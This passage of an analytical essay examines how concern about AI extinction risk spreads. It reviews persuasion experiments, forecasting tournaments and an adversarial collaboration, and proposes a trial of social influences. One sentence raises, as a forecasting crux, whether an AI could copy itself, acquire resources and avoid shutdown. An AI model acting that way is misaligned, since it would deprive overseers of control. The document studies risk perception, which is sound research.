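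For most of the public, "deference" is a better description than "cascade". People in a cascade ignore their own evidence and follow others, but a voter with no evidence of her own about superintelligent machines has none to ignore when she believes a researcher from Anthropic.

If the rise in public worry was a **preference cascade**, in which people start to voice views they already held, private opinion should have changed little. AI Impacts' surveys support this explanation for researchers in general. In December 2024, half of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, 21 months before Hubinger shocked the public with a similar number. His estimate differed mainly in that it covered only ten years and counted only the death of everyone. The survey also shows that such figures had become ordinary among people who published at the main conferences, though they rarely mentioned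 them in public.

The explanation fits the wider public less well. Ordinary Americans had little reason to hide their fears from pollsters in 2025, and most didn't. It seems that they had been vaguely worried for years and that the news of 2026 made them think about it more.

An anonymous survey after September could test the preference cascade among researchers. The news site Cybernews ran one of 103 AI researchers on 1–9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small, and a "major risk" could mean something short of extinction, so these answers can't show whether researchers' views changed after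 September. The next AI Impacts survey could, because its questions stay almost the same from wave to wave. If its median is still about 10%, the September warnings mostly revealed what researchers already thought, but if it has risen to 20%, something changed their minds, and the survey would need to include a question about what did.

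## Experiments and forecasting tournaments that tested persuasion

People often don't know what changed their minds, so asking them is unreliable. A few researchers have instead recorded what people believed about AI, exposed them to arguments, and then asked again. These studies come closest to the random-exposure test, although some had no comparison group and none lasted more than a few months.

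### Five essays on Slate Star Codex

In 2016 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays and rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. The last digit of a reader's birth date determined which essay they read, according to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. Four of the essays argued that AI could be dangerous: an explainer from the website Wait But Why, a draft FAQ by Alexander himself, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a computer simulation and was the placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and two-thirds of readers had no idea who had written the essay they read.

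Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. Readers of the four essays on AI ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group, and the essays did not differ significantly in their effect. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

Most of these readers had no famous author to defer to, so the shift looks more like persuasion by argument than copying. But if the arguments persuaded them, the better essays should have persuaded more people. Several readers disliked Cantor's essay, and one complained that it relied on naming important people who were worried. Cantor pointed out that it was only about a fifth as long as the others. Its effect on the day was still roughly as large as theirs, though more of it had faded a month later, which Alexander attributed to noise. The essays also emphasised different steps in the argument, but none clearly changed beliefs about a particular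 step more than the others did. Alexander suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised their estimates for every step.

The sample was sympathetic and well informed. About 60% of respondents already knew the subject at least fairly well, and only 2% had never heard of the debate. Among the roughly 1,000 who knew a little about it, concern rose by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the average rise.

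One commenter suspected that some readers were being polite to Alexander because they liked him, and wondered whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the experiment. Alexander had asked only half the sample for a rating beforehand, and both halves gave similar results, which makes it less likely that people were raising a rating they remembered. It doesn't rule out politeness. Another commenter noted that 3,627 people had answered the first survey and 2,347 the second. The more than a third who dropped out may have included some whom the essays had annoyed.

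### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI, which also runs the expert panel on AI, gave people much more time to persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and FRI published the results in 2023. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 forecasters took part. About half were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions), and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

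Participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of either experts or superforecasters, then worked in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's reasoning. FRI rewarded both accurate predictions and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus.

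AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI at the end of the tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a report on the follow-up study, gives the tournament's final medians. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and pandemics, but the gap was much wider for AI.

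Putting superforecasters and experts in mixed teams tested deference as well as argument, because each side could see what the other believed. If worry about AI spread easily just through working together, months of contact should have moved the superforecasters further towards the experts' views, and if dismissal spread as easily, the experts should have become less worried.

Critics of the tournament suggested several reasons it might have failed to persuade anyone. Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months of discussion among a dozen other questions was too little. Another participant, Damien Laird, noticed that team members wrote less to each other over time. Peter McCluskey, who had been spending a lot of time on LessWrong, said he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent advances were mostly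 hype, and was unprepared to argue with them. His remark illustrates how a community can leave its members out of practice at defending their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are right.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

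The two groups disagreed about extinction, but their forecasts of AI progress were wrong in the same direction, so an outsider shouldn't count them as two independent sources on how fast AI will improve. The experts' smaller error is a reason to trust them somewhat more on that question, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a highly capable AI would kill anyone.

### The adversarial collaboration

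In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

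The collaboration lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two had to summarise each other's views. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and could question AI risk experts from organisations including Google DeepMind. They therefore had more exposure to the case for worry than the concerned group had to the case against it.

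| Group estimate | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| The same, mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| The same, mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
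| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, nearly all because the concerned group became less worried. Odds better show how much disagreement remained. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the skeptics' odds at the start and still about 208 times at the end.

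Much of even this small shift had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the political response to AI as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to take notice. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public and most of the leading figures in the field seemed to be taking the danger seriously. This apparent rise in concern reduced the participant's own worry because it made a slowdown seem more likely.

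Misunderstanding is also a poor explanation for the remaining gap, because each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side did. The skeptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, and that theoretical arguments deserved little weight without real examples. They also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

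Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would, so it would be useful to ask the same 22 people what they think of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

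Another informative question for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, rather than that they defer to their peers, though both could be true of the same person. The answers show only what participants expected to do, since nobody observed them responding to peers who had actually changed their minds.

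The study's design may have made participants harder to persuade. FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, put them in opposing groups and asked them to explain their positions repeatedly. Someone who joined as a skeptic may have felt awkward about changing sides. But the study did little to recruit skeptics to the worried side, since their median forecast had risen by only 0.02 percentage points after a median of 80 hours' work. Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists a 2025 article about the collaboration in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

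### Trials of AI-risk messages

Ordinary readers seem easier to persuade than superforecasters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, summarises work by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's present harms. This counts against the complaint that such stories distract individual readers from harms such as discrimination.

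Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly gave American adults one of five sets of articles. Four sets explained AI neutrally, and the fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, collected published warnings about catastrophic risks. After reading it, 97 people took a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. But results on the most relevant questions, about people losing control of AI, were inconclusive, possibly in part because participants saw different statements about control before and after reading.

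Hou and colleagues also compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' earlier answers, not with the answers of people who read the neutral articles. They have published their data, so another researcher could still make that comparison. In their main experiment, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' opinions, which suggests that the content of the warnings mattered more than human-sounding language.

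In his survey of AI experts, Field randomly assigned participants one of four readings. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as Alexander's. Field thinks the result suggests that experts' worldviews are settled. Some readers disliked what they read, and one dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

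A live event produced a larger shift. At the Harvard discussion in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people before and after. Their average estimate of the danger rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most did not change their estimate, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

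Newcomers to the subject changed their views the most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine became more worried and none became less worried. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less so. We would expect this pattern if the arguments persuaded people, because experts had heard them before, but also if people deferred to the speaker, because newcomers had the least basis for disagreeing with him. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt obliged to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll.

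### What weak persuasion leaves unexplained

These results count against the idea that worry about AI passes easily between strangers. Superforecasters didn't become much more worried after working alongside worried experts for months, nor did a smaller group that then spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject. Skeptical views also didn't spread easily.

If 80 hours of reading and debate barely move an intelligent person, it is hard to believe that the typical concerned participant reached 25% just by working through the same arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may differ so much partly because of worldviews that are hard to put into words, or influences unrelated to evidence. Those influences could include friends and employers. Selection could also play a part. Superforecasters earn the title by predicting events over short periods, when things usually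 change slowly, and people who already find theoretical dangers compelling are more likely to go into AI safety.

Small effects may also add up. In Alexander's experiment, an essay raised concern by half a point, and about a third of a point remained a month later. If every essay had the same lasting effect and the effects simply added, about 15 essays would move someone from 3 to 8 on the scale. The effects probably don't add so neatly, since the tenth essay will repeat much of the first. But someone who has read LessWrong for five years has read far more than 15 essays, so the small effect of one essay doesn't show that years of reading had a small effect on them.

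The studies can't distinguish these explanations because they left out the influences that critics consider most important. No participant gained a housemate, close friends or a career by agreeing. FRI paid participants for their time and offered prizes, but it didn't offer jobs that depended on their views.

### A trial of friendship, status and work

A trial could vary those channels without asking anyone to lie. For example, researchers could run an eight-week discussion course for about 980 university students who have no firm opinion on AI catastrophe. Each group of six students would have two friendly hosts a few years older, who would organise dinners, give career advice and recommend students for jobs. The hosts could state their sincere views on AI but not argue for them, so that students would learn the hosts' conclusions without the reasons.

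| Influence | What a lottery would decide | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Whether a group reads the strongest case for the danger or the strongest case against it | The readings themselves move opinion |
| Friendship | Whether both hosts are worried or both are unworried | Students adopt the views of people they like and trust |
| Status | Whether the hosts see a student's final answer | Students say what the hosts want to hear |
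| Employment | Whether a student gets a placement at an AI safety nonprofit or an equally paid one at an unrelated nonprofit | Working in the field changes beliefs |

The first two lotteries would be independent, so some groups would read the case for the danger with unworried hosts, and others would read the case against it with worried hosts. This would distinguish shared reasoning, in which opinions follow the readings, from copying, in which they follow the hosts. A separate research team would also question all students privately, to learn whether those whose hosts saw their answers had changed their minds or only their public statements. The team would ask again a year later, when many of the friendships would have faded.

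The number of students needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If answers on Alexander's scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a trial needs about 390 independent people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. Students who meet every week will influence one another, so they aren't fully independent. If the correlation between their answers is 0.05, a group of six counts as 4.8 independent people under the earlier formula, so the trial needs about 490 students on each side. The same 980 students can be used to test both the readings and the hosts.

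Fewer students would get placements because placements cost much more. With 100 students in each kind of job, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more, which is twice the effect of an essay. Three-month placements for 200 students at $5,000 a month would cost $3 million. Paying all 980 students for three hours a week at $16.50 an hour, the rate Hou and colleagues planned for, would add about $390,000. Including wages for the hosts, the trial would cost roughly $4 million, a little over 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone.

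The course would last only eight weeks, so a null result wouldn't rule out stronger influence among long-standing friends. Hosts also differ in charm, so the trial would need several dozen on each side. Critics would have good reason to distrust the trial if one of the field's own donors ran it. A worried researcher and a skeptical one should choose the readings together and publish their predictions before the course begins.
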